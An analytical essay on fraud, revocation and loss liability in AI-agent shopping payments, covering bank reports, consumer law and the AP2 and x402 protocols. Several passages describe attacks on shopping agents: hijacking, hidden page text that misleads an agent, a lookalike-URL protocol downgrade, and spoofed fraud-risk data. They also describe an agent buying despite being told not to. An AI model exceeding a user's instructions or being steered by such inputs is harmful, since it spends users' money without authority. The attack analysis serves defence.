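On September 22, 2026, six banks called for that kind of disclosure in a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks were Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary, ASB Bank. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that their customers were enthusiastic about agentic commerce, but that the banks warned the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. "Consumers are unclear ..." the banks wrote.

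The banks objected to agents that ask customers for card details and type them into websites. They also warned that agents could steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. That risk is real, but banks have a commercial reason to raise it, because they earn fees when customers pay by card.

Darth Sahara (2026), in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, adds that the banks expect criminals to hijack or impersonate agents and sellers, and that merchants could face a surge of payment disputes. The report sets out five principles: transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between platforms. These are too general for a developer to implement, but two of the banks' requests are more specific. They want a rule requiring disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction and, according to PYMNTS's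 *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment.

Banks are late to this discussion. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology.

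### Three fields worth sharing

The first useful field is an agent indicator, which would record whether an agent placed the order, which platform runs the agent and whether the user approved the exact purchase. A hijacked agent could leave the field blank, so a blank shouldn't count as proof that a person was shopping. Having the payment network fill it in would be better. Visa, for example, ties payment tokens to particular agents, so it can recognise an agent's purchase from the token. Adding the agent's software version would help issuers tell an update from an attack.

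An agent protocol also needs a reason code for refusals. Without one, an agent can't tell whether to try again, ask the user or give up. Card networks already distinguish declines that a merchant may retry from those it may not. An agent protocol needs a few more values, such as "over the limit", "user approval needed", "under review" and "authority withdrawn". The codes should stay fairly vague about suspected fraud, because a thief who learned that an order was refused for being the eleventh in an hour would stop at ten next time.

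The third is a fraud report. Issuers already report confirmed card fraud to the networks, but those reports weren't designed to record whether someone stole a token, hijacked an agent or set up a fake shop. A common report format should include the type of fraud, the time, the shop, the agent's key and an identifier for the mandate. It should also distinguish suspected fraud from confirmed fraud, because customers make mistakes and a dishonest shop could file false reports about a rival. The contents of the basket can usually stay private. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent so that companies can check the details they need for a fraud investigation without seeing everything else.

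### Holding a payment

A hold gives someone time to investigate before the money or the goods are gone. When a customer pays by card, the grocer can wait to pack the order after the issuer has authorised the payment. Bank transfers move faster, so regulators have given banks powers to delay them. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer requests it. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious incoming transfer to an individual for up to 72 hours.

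Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on what a delay would cost an honest customer. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and d the cost of delaying an honest one. If the check reliably finds the fraud, a hold is worth it when:

p > d / (L + d)

For a $74 grocery order where a delay costs the household about $2 in inconvenience, the threshold is 2/76, or about 3%. For a $74 concert ticket that may sell out, the delay might cost the buyer $50, which raises the threshold to about 40%. The issuer doesn't know how urgent the purchase is, but the agent could send a "needed by" time with the order. A hijacked agent would mark everything as urgent, so the issuer should treat the time as a request.

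The agent also has to be told that the payment is on hold, or it may reorder the groceries elsewhere, as it might after a delayed confirmation. The specification should define a "held" status with a deadline, after which the payment either goes through or fails permanently. The issuer can decide what triggers a hold.

### Fifteen minutes or a day

If the agent itself has been hijacked, holding one payment isn't enough. Suppose an attacker makes it buy 30 items an hour at $40 each. The expected loss is the number of purchases per hour, times the price, times the number of hours before the agent's authority ends:

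- After 15 minutes: 30 × $40 × 0.25 = $300
- After a day: 30 × $40 × 24 = $28,800

Every purchase is below the user's $80 limit. A properly enforced $300 monthly budget would stop the attacker at the same point as the 15-minute cut-off, so a household with a small budget has less need to withdraw an agent's authority quickly. A platform still needs fast withdrawal because an attacker who hijacked 10,000 such households' agents could spend $3 million without exceeding anyone's budget. Such an attack is plausible, since Darth Sahara reports that details of a serious zero-day flaw in Meta's Muse, one with no fix when it came to light, emerged around the time of the banks' report.

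Authority can expire, or someone can revoke it. Expiry works even if nobody notices an attack. Revocation can take effect within seconds, but someone must first notice the attack, and every verifier must then receive the revocation. If the household takes six hours to notice, it loses $7,200 even if revocation is then instant.

However, expiry only helps if the attacker can't renew the authority, so the relevant lifetime is that of the longest-lived permission the agent can use by itself. Under Verifiable Intent, a hijacked agent could keep signing new orders until the user's limits expired, up to 30 days later. At the rate in the example, with no budget or other safeguard, the loss over 30 days would reach $864,000.

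A better arrangement would let the user sign once a month but require the agent to get a new pass from the credential provider every 15 minutes to keep buying. The provider would stop issuing passes as soon as the user, the platform or the issuer reported a problem. If the report came at a random moment, the current pass would have about seven and a half minutes left on average, enough for $150 of purchases. Where the agent already needs a new payment token from the provider for each order, as in AP2, the provider can check for revocation each time and avoid that delay.

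### What happened with web certificates

A website's certificate shows that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke the certificate, but browsers need a way to check whether this has happened. At first, they downloaded lists of revoked certificates, which grew inconveniently long. Engineers then created the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser check one certificate at a time with the issuing organisation.

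These queries slowed down browsing and revealed to the organisation which sites people visited. If no answer came, most browsers loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at one organisation could have blocked thousands of sites. But an attacker who could intercept the connection could usually block the query too, so the check failed when users most needed it. Chrome dropped most of these queries in 2012. In 2015, Yabing Liu and colleagues found that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation.

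Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, was answering about 340 billion OCSP queries a month when it announced plans to end the service. It shut the service down in August 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. The industry is also cutting the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 by 2029. Revocation continues through compact lists that Firefox and Chrome now download in the background, but browsers depend less on a live answer from the issuing organisation.

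Six days would be far too long for a shopping agent, which could spend $172,800 in that time at the example's rate. Payments have one advantage over web browsing, because the agent already has to contact a credential provider or an issuer, which can check the agent's status during the same exchange and refuse if it can't get an answer. The web's problem is more likely to recur with shops that store copies of agents' public keys. A shop that refreshes its copies once a day could accept a hijacked agent for hours after the agent's platform withdraws the key.

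A revocation message also needs a defined scope. A user who loses a phone wants to stop one agent, while a platform with a faulty update may need to stop one version of its agent. Revoking the platform's main key would cut off every customer, including those waiting for food orders. Users should be able to revoke their own mandates at any time, and platforms, issuers and networks should be able to revoke whatever they issued. Shops should be able to report problems but not revoke authority, because otherwise one shop could stop a customer from buying elsewhere.

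The specification also has to cover orders already under way. If the user revokes a mandate while the grocer is packing a genuine $74 basket, cancelling the order automatically would waste food. The simplest rule is for revocation to block only new orders, with a separate message to request that shops cancel existing orders they haven't shipped.

### Return rates on American bank debits

Nacha, which writes the rules for American bank debits and credits on the ACH network, looks at patterns across payments as well as at single payments. If customers report more than 0.5% of a business's debits as unauthorised over about two months, the business's bank must explain this to Nacha and bring the rate down, or risk a fine. Nacha may also open an inquiry if more than 3% of debits fail because of closed accounts or wrong details, or if more than 15% are returned for any reason.

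These thresholds make the bank responsible for the businesses it brings into the network but don't specify how it should find the bad ones. Card networks could apply the same idea to agent platforms by counting confirmed fraud reports per thousand orders. They would need a minimum number of orders, because a single report would put a platform with 150 orders above 0.5%. Customers also generally have 60 days to report an unauthorised debit, so a hijacked agent could do a lot of damage before the rate rose.

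Under Nacha rules that took effect in 2026, businesses and banks that send payments must look for fraud in advance by maintaining procedures reasonably intended to identify fraudulent payments. Receiving banks must do the same for incoming credits. The rules have applied to the largest participants since March and to the rest since June. All of them must review their procedures at least once a year, but Nacha doesn't prescribe any model or score.

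Nacha has standardised some of the data. It now requires online purchases to include the description "PURCHASE" and wage payments to include "PAYROLL", so that banks can tell which behaviour is normal for each. An agent indicator would let banks do the same for payments made by agents.

The new rules cover payments that someone approved under "false pretenses", for example because a criminal posed as a supplier. But this category excludes disputes over fake or poor-quality goods. A bank could therefore follow the rules and still let through a payment for a $60 hamper that was unwanted or didn't exist.

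### Pix and the money that has already moved

Pix transfers arrive in seconds, so Brazil's central bank introduced a special return mechanism in November 2021. A victim has 80 days to report a fraud. The victim's bank notifies the receiving bank, which blocks whatever money is left in the account. The banks have up to seven days to investigate, and if they agree it was fraud, the receiving bank sends back what it blocked.

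In the early years of Pix's recovery mechanism, victims got back less than a tenth of the money they reported lost to fraud. Criminals moved it through several accounts within minutes, and the original mechanism could block money only in the first account, where there was usually little left. Losses to Pix fraud rose to about 4.9 billion reais in 2024, roughly 70% more than in 2023. Since October 2025, banks have had to let customers file a claim in their app without speaking to anyone. From February 2026, the central bank also required banks to trace the money into later accounts and block it there.

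The mechanism has some use despite its low recovery rate, because even a failed claim identifies an account that other banks can watch. But the low rate suggests that a common return message is much more useful if the report arrives before the money has been moved again. An agent platform that notices a hijacking should therefore be able to file reports for all affected customers at once, instead of waiting for each of them to find a strange charge.

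The Pix mechanism also excludes commercial disputes and transfers that customers send to the wrong person by mistake. If an agent misread an instruction and paid an honest shop, the mechanism would not cover the payment, and the customer would get a refund only if the shop agreed.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

A stablecoin is a digital currency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Once a stablecoin payment on a blockchain is final, the network has no equivalent of a card chargeback or a Pix return. The recipient can choose to send the money back, but no bank has a duty to answer the customer's complaint. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that Zelle, an American service for instant bank transfers, had already attracted scams because its payments were fast and irreversible.

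The issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze the coins at a given address. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law, requires the issuers it licenses to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize coins. Freezing helps in large investigations, but it won't do much for a household that has lost $74, because a thief can swap the coins for another currency before anyone obtains an order. Freezing the coins also doesn't return them to the victim.

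Developers have proposed two ways of returning a payment. In 2022, researchers at Stanford described tokens with a short dispute period, during which a victim could ask a panel of judges to freeze a payment and then reverse it. Anyone who accepted such a token could have it taken back, which makes it less useful as money. In 2025, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, published a design that affects only payments made through it. A smart contract holds the buyer's money for a set time, and an arbiter can release it to the seller or refund the buyer but can't send it anywhere else.

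Circle's approach suits shopping better, since a grocer could receive the $74 after delivery. But someone has to pay the arbiter, so it makes no sense for one-cent purchases on x402, where a low balance in the agent's wallet is enough protection. Wallets could require a refundable payment above an amount the user chooses, and the specification would need a field showing whether a seller accepts one. Regulators are starting to look at these questions too, and Pinsent Masons reports that a British Treasury consultation on payment rules covers stablecoins and payments by AI agents.

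### What to publish and what to keep private

Fraud detection rules work better when they are secret, although engineers usually distrust security that depends on secrecy. An attacker who knows a rule can change their behaviour to avoid it. If every issuer announced that it would investigate any agent that made 30 purchases an hour, attackers would limit hijacked agents to 29. A good signature scheme, by contrast, stays safe when everyone knows how it works, because an attacker still lacks the key.

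A single public model would also have the same weaknesses everywhere it was used. When issuers use different models, a thief who learns to fool one may still fail at the next. Issuers can still learn from each other's cases as long as they describe them the same way. So the specification should define the agent indicator, the reason codes, the fraud report, the "held" status and the revocation message, while each company keeps its scores, thresholds and combinations of signals private.

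Networks should decide how quickly their members must act on a report or a revocation, because the right deadline depends on the payment rail. A one-day deadline may be fast enough for a bank debit that takes a day to settle, but it would be too slow for Pix, which settles payments in seconds.

Private rules make wrongful refusals harder to challenge. A small developer whose agent is suddenly refused by half the shops can't tell whether a model misclassified the agent or a competitor filed false reports. The issuer could fix this without revealing its thresholds by confirming that a fraud report contributed to the refusal, naming the type of fraud alleged, and giving the developer a way to send evidence to a person who can correct the record.

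## Who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong

Some bad orders will get past every safeguard, and somebody then has to pay for them. Suppose the grocery user runs into three problems in one year, each costing $70:

- A thief gets hold of the user's card details and has groceries delivered to another address.
- The user asks for five apples, and the agent orders $70 worth.
- A seller on an approved marketplace misleads the agent, which buys a $70 box of coffee.

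Whether the user gets the money back depends mainly on the payment method and on whether the law counts the purchase as authorised.

### Credit cards

Since 1970, American law has limited a cardholder's losses from unauthorised credit card use to $50. If a cardholder disputes a purchase, the issuer has to prove that the cardholder authorised it. If a thief bought groceries with the card, the cardholder would therefore lose at most $50, and usually nothing, because the big card networks promise zero liability for unauthorised purchases.

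The apple order is a harder case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by a person without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and without any benefit to the cardholder. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's behaviour gives a shop good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use the card. A user who connects a card to an agent and sends it shopping has probably given it that authority, even if it buys far too many apples, but courts don't have to read the rule that way. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, considers it unclear how the wording applies to AI agents.

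A signed limit could help the user if the agent exceeds it. If a mandate caps orders at $80 and the agent spends $92, a company that received the limit can't easily claim it thought the agent was allowed to spend more. But under AP2, the price limit normally goes to the credential provider, not the shop, so the shop could still make that claim. The limit also wouldn't help with the $70 of apples, because that order was under the cap.

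Whether or not the user authorised the coffee purchase, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, normally by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. That should cover coffee the seller falsely described as organic, but it may not cover accurately described coffee that the agent bought because of hidden text on the page. In that case, the user would have to argue that the seller deceived the agent. Cardholders can raise such claims against the issuer, but generally only for purchases above $50 made in their own state or within 100 miles of home, and state law determines where an online purchase took place.

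### Debit cards

Debit cards come under a different law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It caps the customer's loss at $50 if they report the theft within two days of discovering it, and at $500 if they report it within 60 days. After that there is no cap. The bank has to prove authorisation here too, so the customer should recover most or all of the money the thief spent.

The user is worse off with the apples. BankersOnline's *Unauthorized Authorized Debits* quotes the official commentary, under which a customer who gives another person an "access device" (a card, code or other means of reaching the account) is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop. The commentary gives a family member and a co-worker as examples of such a person.

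Neither obvious way of applying this to an agent helps the user. If the agent's company counts as the person who received the access device, the user is liable for its mistakes. If the agent is only a tool, like a browser, the user made the payment. The user's best argument is probably that a restricted payment token gives access only within its restrictions, and that a signed limit gives the bank advance notice of what isn't authorised. This argument might defeat a $92 charge, but again not a $70 charge for apples.

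Debit law also gives customers no general right to dispute goods that a seller misdescribed, so any dispute over the coffee depends on the card network's own rules.

Banks can try to settle these questions in their contracts. According to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents use their accounts.

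### What the card networks add

Card networks let customers dispute charges for misdescribed or undelivered goods, whether they paid by debit or credit card. The networks also decide which company covers the refund. In online fraud, the merchant usually pays and loses the goods as well.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments in April 2026. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The cardholder must define payment instructions and acknowledge this responsibility. TinyFish also found no dispute code for agent errors in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. The shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so a dispute over the apples fits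 no obvious category.

American Express, which runs a network and issues most of its own cards, has promised to go further. Under terms announced in April 2026 in *The next generation of commerce*, it would cover purchases in which a registered agent departs from the cardholder's authenticated intent. The agent must have sent that intent to American Express, and the customer must first start a return where possible. The protection may not apply when the intent is subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". A user would have a good claim over a request for five apples but probably not over one for nice apples.

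Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Its total transactions grew faster over roughly the same period, from about 138 billion a year to about 258 billion, so the share that customers disputed fell. Agents could reverse that trend. The Merchant Risk Council, a trade group, expects honest mistakes and buyer's remorse to cause more trouble than traditional fraud.

### Stablecoins

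Stablecoin payments have no chargebacks, so a user who pays from their own wallet loses $70 in all three cases unless the seller agrees to a refund or the payment went through a contract that allows one. The user could sue a dishonest coffee seller, but $70 is too little to justify a lawsuit.

If a company holds the stablecoins for the user, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act might apply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that interpretation in January 2025 and withdrew it in May, which left the question open.

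| | Credit card law | Debit card law | Card network rules | Stablecoin from own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details or wallet key | User loses at most $50 | User loses at most $50 if they report it promptly | User normally loses nothing; the merchant often pays | User pays |
| Agent misread the request | User probably pays | User probably pays | User pays, unless the shop accepts a return or the issuer offers extra cover | User pays |
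| Seller misled the agent | User can dispute a false description; hidden text is harder | No general right | User can dispute a false description; hidden text is harder | User pays, unless the seller refunds |

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose new payment rails because they are cheaper. Suppose a shop takes $1 off the coffee for stablecoin payments. An agent that looks only for the lowest total will accept, and the user will lose the right to dispute a $70 purchase to save $1. The limits the user signs should therefore specify which payment rails the agent may use.

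### Britain and the European Union

Liability under British and EU law also depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, but the bank's records carry less weight. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer can lose at most £35 or €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove authorisation, and a record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough. A valid mandate would therefore be evidence of authorisation but not conclusive proof.

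Shoppers there can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Users could therefore undo many agent errors without anyone having to decide who was at fault. The user could return the coffee, perhaps paying the postage. The right excludes food that spoils quickly, so it wouldn't help with the apples. American federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

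British credit card issuers share liability for a seller's false statements only when the item costs more than £100, so the coffee isn't covered.

None of these rules was written for agents. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, reported in November 2026 that no American, EU or British law in force settled who pays for agents' errors. The European Commission dropped its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the price of an unwanted purchase.

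### What AP2's records can show

AP2's mandates and receipts let someone reconstruct an order after a complaint. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, whoever investigates has to:

1. check the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done
2. recalculate the hash of the merchant's signed order
3. confirm that the checkout receipt refers to that checkout mandate
4. check the payment mandate against the same order
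5. confirm that the payment receipt refers to that payment mandate.

If everything matches, the records are good evidence of what the user and each company saw. In the theft, the lack of a mandate signed with the user's key would support the user, unless the thief had also signed one on the user's phone.

If the user approved the exact apple order on the trusted surface, the signed record shows that they accepted $70 of apples. If the agent bought them under an open mandate, the record shows only that the order was within the limits. The request for five apples isn't part of AP2's dispute evidence. For the coffee, the seller's signed order proves a false description only if it contains the description, and it won't contain the hidden text.

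Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require agents like this one to keep real-time records of their actions and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. The bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the companies' systems.

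AP2 leaves retention, retrieval and dispute resolution outside its scope, and each omission could decide a case.

The agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, and the agent, credential provider, network or payment processor may be able to supply the payment mandate. Most customers complain to the issuer, which is not among these parties unless it also acts as the credential provider. AP2 has no standard message for requesting the records, although the specification describes one as useful and suggests the payment mandate's transaction ID as the key.

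TinyFish reports that Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. Cardholders often have 120 days to open a dispute, so a merchant could delete its record just before a late complaint arrives. British and EU customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A retention period of about 14 months would cover both, but it would also mean keeping a household's shopping records for longer.

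A company may benefit from losing a record that counts against it. Card networks already deal with this for merchants, because a merchant that doesn't answer a chargeback loses the dispute. They could apply the same rule to an agent platform that can't produce a record of the user's instruction.

Some of the evidence merchants use today will become less reliable. Under a rule Visa introduced in 2023 to protect small businesses from false fraud claims, a merchant can point to earlier purchases that the customer didn't dispute and that share details with the disputed one, such as the IP address, device or delivery address. But a matching IP address is weak evidence when a platform's customers all share its servers. A mandate tied to one user's key would be much stronger evidence.

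### A record of the seller's terms

AP2 establishes what the user authorised but not the seller's terms of sale. Suppose the coffee seller's policy allowed returns when the user made the purchase, but the seller changed it a week later. The user would need proof of the old policy.

The Legal Context Protocol lets either side of a purchase show which terms applied to it. Its stewards are the company Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute hearings. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent retrieves the seller's terms before buying and checks them against a hash quoted for the transaction. The payment carries that hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy and show that the result matches the hash in the payment.

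Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field, the web address of a file containing the terms. The hash, the buyer's signed acceptance and the dispute process are optional. A seller that supplies only the address can replace the file the next day, and the user may have no proof of what it contained before. Even with a hash, someone has to keep the original file, because the text cannot be recovered from the hash.

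The record can also work against the user. Most American states have laws that let two pieces of software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the agent accepted a 50% fee for returns, the Legal Context Protocol would help the seller prove it. The protocol's documentation acknowledges that a signature alone doesn't show that the agent had authority to accept that fee. Consumer law may also cancel an unfair term. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block payments, so the buyer's own software probably has to pause the purchase.

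For small purchases, proof may not help much without a cheap way to use it, since an arbitrator would cost far more than a box of coffee. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* therefore suggests that sellers with many low-value sales use a trusted intermediary to compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time the payment settles.

### What happened when networks moved the loss

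#### Chip cards

On October 1, 2015, the American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in shops. Issuers had usually covered these losses. From then on, if a thief copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a shop without a chip reader, the merchant's bank bore the loss and normally passed it on to the merchant. The change did not apply to petrol pumps until 2021.

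Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at merchants that had upgraded to chip readers. But thieves who could no longer use copied cards in shops could still type stolen numbers into websites. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was also growing, so the switch to chips doesn't explain the whole rise.

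Criminals could avoid safeguards on agent payments in a similar way. If networks moved losses onto companies that failed to check mandates, but only for orders that carried a mandate, thieves would have a good reason to use agents that fill in ordinary web forms, since those orders carry none. A liability rule would have to cover those orders as well.

#### 3-D Secure

Visa introduced 3-D Secure in 2001 to make online card payments safer. The shopper's bank asked for a password during checkout, and if the shop supported the system, the bank generally bore the loss from fraud instead of the shop.

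In a 2010 paper, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson argued that 3-D Secure spread because of this incentive, despite its poor design. The password box often appeared inside the shop's page with no visible web address, so customers couldn't tell whether the request came from their bank. Some banks let people choose a password during a purchase after answering an easy question, such as one about their date of birth. Banks could also use their terms to hold customers responsible for payments made with the password. Losses could therefore shift from merchants to customers, who had no say in the design.

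AP2 could avoid SET's fate by attracting merchants as 3-D Secure does, with protection from fraud losses. A shop that properly checked a mandate would not bear the loss, so network rules would have to assign it to the issuer or the agent's company and stop either from passing it to the user through its terms.

#### British scam refunds

Both of those shifts concerned payments the customer hadn't made. Britain now also requires refunds for some payments the customer did authorise.

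The banks first tried giving customers better information. Since 2020, the largest British banks have used a service called Confirmation of Payee to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. It catches misdirected payments and some frauds, but losses from authorised payment scams rose from £421 million in 2020 to £583 million in 2021. Criminals could tell victims to ignore the warning. An agent might do better, because ordinary code can block every mismatched payment regardless of what a criminal tells the agent.

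Since October 7, 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom a criminal tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can normally deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. Vulnerable customers are exempt from the deduction and the negligence test.

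In the first nine months, victims got back about 88% of the money lost in cases the rules covered, compared with roughly two-thirds of scam losses in 2023. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases. Critics had worried that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. In the first half of 2025, there were 8% fewer scam cases than a year earlier, but the total lost was 12% higher. That doesn't look like widespread carelessness, but it also doesn't show that the refunds made banks better at stopping scams.

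The British rules would cover very little of what can go wrong with an agent, because they don't apply to card payments and they exclude disputes with genuine sellers. They could cover a bank transfer to a fake coffee shop, but not a real shop's misleading listing or the apples case.

### Who should pay for the apples?

The most contested case is the agent's own mistake, because the shop did nothing wrong and no criminal was involved.

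#### The user

Visa's rule, as TinyFish describes it, puts this loss on the user, and PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. Making users bear the loss gives them a reason to write clear instructions and set sensible limits. It also avoids false claims, since nobody can gain by pretending the agent misunderstood.

Users can do little about a model's errors. A household may see one wrong order a year, so it can't tell whether the agent is unusually bad. The agent's company sees thousands and can fix the cause, but if users bear the loss, errors hurt the company only when customers leave.

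#### The agent's company

At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doesn't think it is time for new laws on agents but has warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, according to Chargeflow.

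The company can usually prevent these errors at the lowest cost, but it is hard to decide what counts as an error. A user who asked for "some fruit" and got $70 of apples gave a poor instruction, and someone who has already eaten the apples may claim to have asked for five. American Express's conditions address much of this by requiring a record of the user's intent and an attempt to return the goods. A British-style deduction of £100 would suit groceries badly because it exceeds the value of the whole order. A limit on the number of unexplained claims each year would work better.

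If a rule excused the company whenever the user had approved the order, the company could protect itself by asking for approval constantly, and users would stop reading the requests. An approval should count heavily against the user only if the screen made the mistake easy to see, for example by showing that the household normally buys five apples.

People who run their own agents have no company to claim against, so they would bear their own losses under this rule. That seems fair if they chose the software and could change it. A small developer that serves other people is in a harder position and would probably need insurance.

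#### The merchant

A grocer could notice that $70 of apples is an odd order for a household, and it can often resell any that are returned. But it doesn't know what the user asked the agent to buy, and the customer might want that many apples to make cider. If merchants had to pay every time an agent misread a request, many would block agents or charge them more.

Merchants should bear the loss when they or their own software give the agent false information. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot. The same reasoning would apply if a shop's sales agent gave a shopping agent false information about the coffee.

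#### A split

Companies could also agree to share the loss. This sounds fair, but it weakens each company's reason to prevent the error. Suppose one order in 200 goes wrong and costs $70, which is an average of 35 cents an order. The agent's company could halve the errors with an extra check that costs 10 cents an order. The check saves 17.5 cents, so it is worth having. But if the company bears only half the losses, it saves 8.75 cents and won't spend the 10. In general, a company with a share s of the loss will pay for a safeguard of cost c only if:

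s × (reduction in expected loss) > c

Here the company would need to bear at least 57% of the loss. Splitting the loss works better when two companies can each prevent part of the harm in different ways. In a British scam, the sending bank can question the payment and the receiving bank can close the criminal's account, so making each bear half the loss gives both a reason to act. When an agent misreads a request for apples, only the agent's company can prevent the harm.

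Users also have no say in a negotiated split. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules that bind developers and marketplaces as well as banks and merchants. Such rules could work, as they did for cards, where zero-liability policies went beyond what the law required. Wagman argues that deciding in advance who bears losses would also let insurers price the risk. But a law should set the minimum protection, since companies that all want to avoid a loss can most easily agree to pass it to the user.

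A reasonable starting point is that a company pays when it fails to check a limit it was required to check, a seller pays for losses caused by its false statements, and the agent's company pays when the order clearly contradicts a recorded instruction. The user would bear the loss from a vague instruction but keep any right to return the goods.

### Should the specification assign the loss?

The history of chip cards suggests that a payment protocol shouldn't assign losses. EMVCo's specifications define how the card and the reader communicate, and the networks decide who pays for fraud. British liability rules changed in 2005 and American ones in 2015, and neither country needed its own chip. A protocol that assigned losses would have to follow consumer law in every country where agents shop, because it couldn't override that law.

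Some developers want the protocol to do more. In the draft *ADRP*, Stone (2026) proposes a standard set of messages and stages for disputes between agents. Stone rejects the assumption that valid cryptographic proof means a seller has fulfilled the contract. Standard messages for opening a dispute, requesting evidence and reporting the result would be useful on any payment rail, and they don't require the protocol to decide who wins.

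A specification that only supplies evidence still influences who pays. If it preserves the user's signature but not the user's request, the agent's company can prove that the user agreed to the limits, but the user can't prove that the agent ignored the request. The specification should therefore require a hash of the original request, and the agent's company should store the text and make a copy available to the user. The specification should also define how to retrieve the records and state that a valid mandate is not conclusive proof of authorisation. Networks and regulators can then set the retention period and the consequences of failing to produce a record.

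x402 and similar systems may have no network to set those consequences. So besides the field for refundable payments, the protocol should have a field where the seller states, before the agent pays, who would hear a dispute.

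## Getting many implementers to apply the safeguards

A specification can require sellers to say who would hear a dispute, but one company has to write the software that fills in that field, and another has to refuse orders that leave it blank. If either company skips its part, the user may have no safeguard.

### How a safeguard goes missing

Developers in a hurry are most likely to leave out optional fields, because their software works without them. x402's payment identifier and A2A's card signature are optional. A company may also implement only part of a check, as when FARIGATE's verifier records an AP2 budget without enforcing it. And a specification can give a duty to the wrong party, as AP2 does when it relies on the agent not to present overlapping mandates.

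Sample code can spread an unsafe default even if the specification never recommends it. Aviv and colleagues found that in AP2's reference implementation, the shopping agent fills in the data about fraud risk and no verifier checks where the data came from. A thief with a stolen card could run their own agent and have it report that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. A payment processor that had copied the sample code would skip the real check.

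An attacker may also be able to disable a safeguard by steering both sides to an older version of the protocol. In one AP2 demonstration, the attacker advertises a web address for the protocol with the digit "1" in place of the letter "l". An agent that accepts near matches connects to a server that supports only version 0.1, which lacks the later defences against replay. Every signature check still passes, so neither the shopper nor the merchant notices.

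Web browsers once had a similar weakness. If a secure connection failed, they tried again with an older version of the encryption protocol, and an attacker could deliberately cause the failure. In 2014, Google researchers used an attack called POODLE to force browsers back to a version from 1996 this way. AP2 could guard against such downgrades by having the trusted surface write the lowest acceptable version into the mandate. The credential provider would then refuse anything older, even if the attacker had fooled the agent.

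### What the x402 audit found

Li and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities when they audited three x402 software kits and four live servers. They looked for six safeguards in each kit.

| Safeguard | Coinbase's TypeScript kit | Python kit | Rust kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject payments outside a time window | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collect the money before delivering | Yes | No | In its slower mode |
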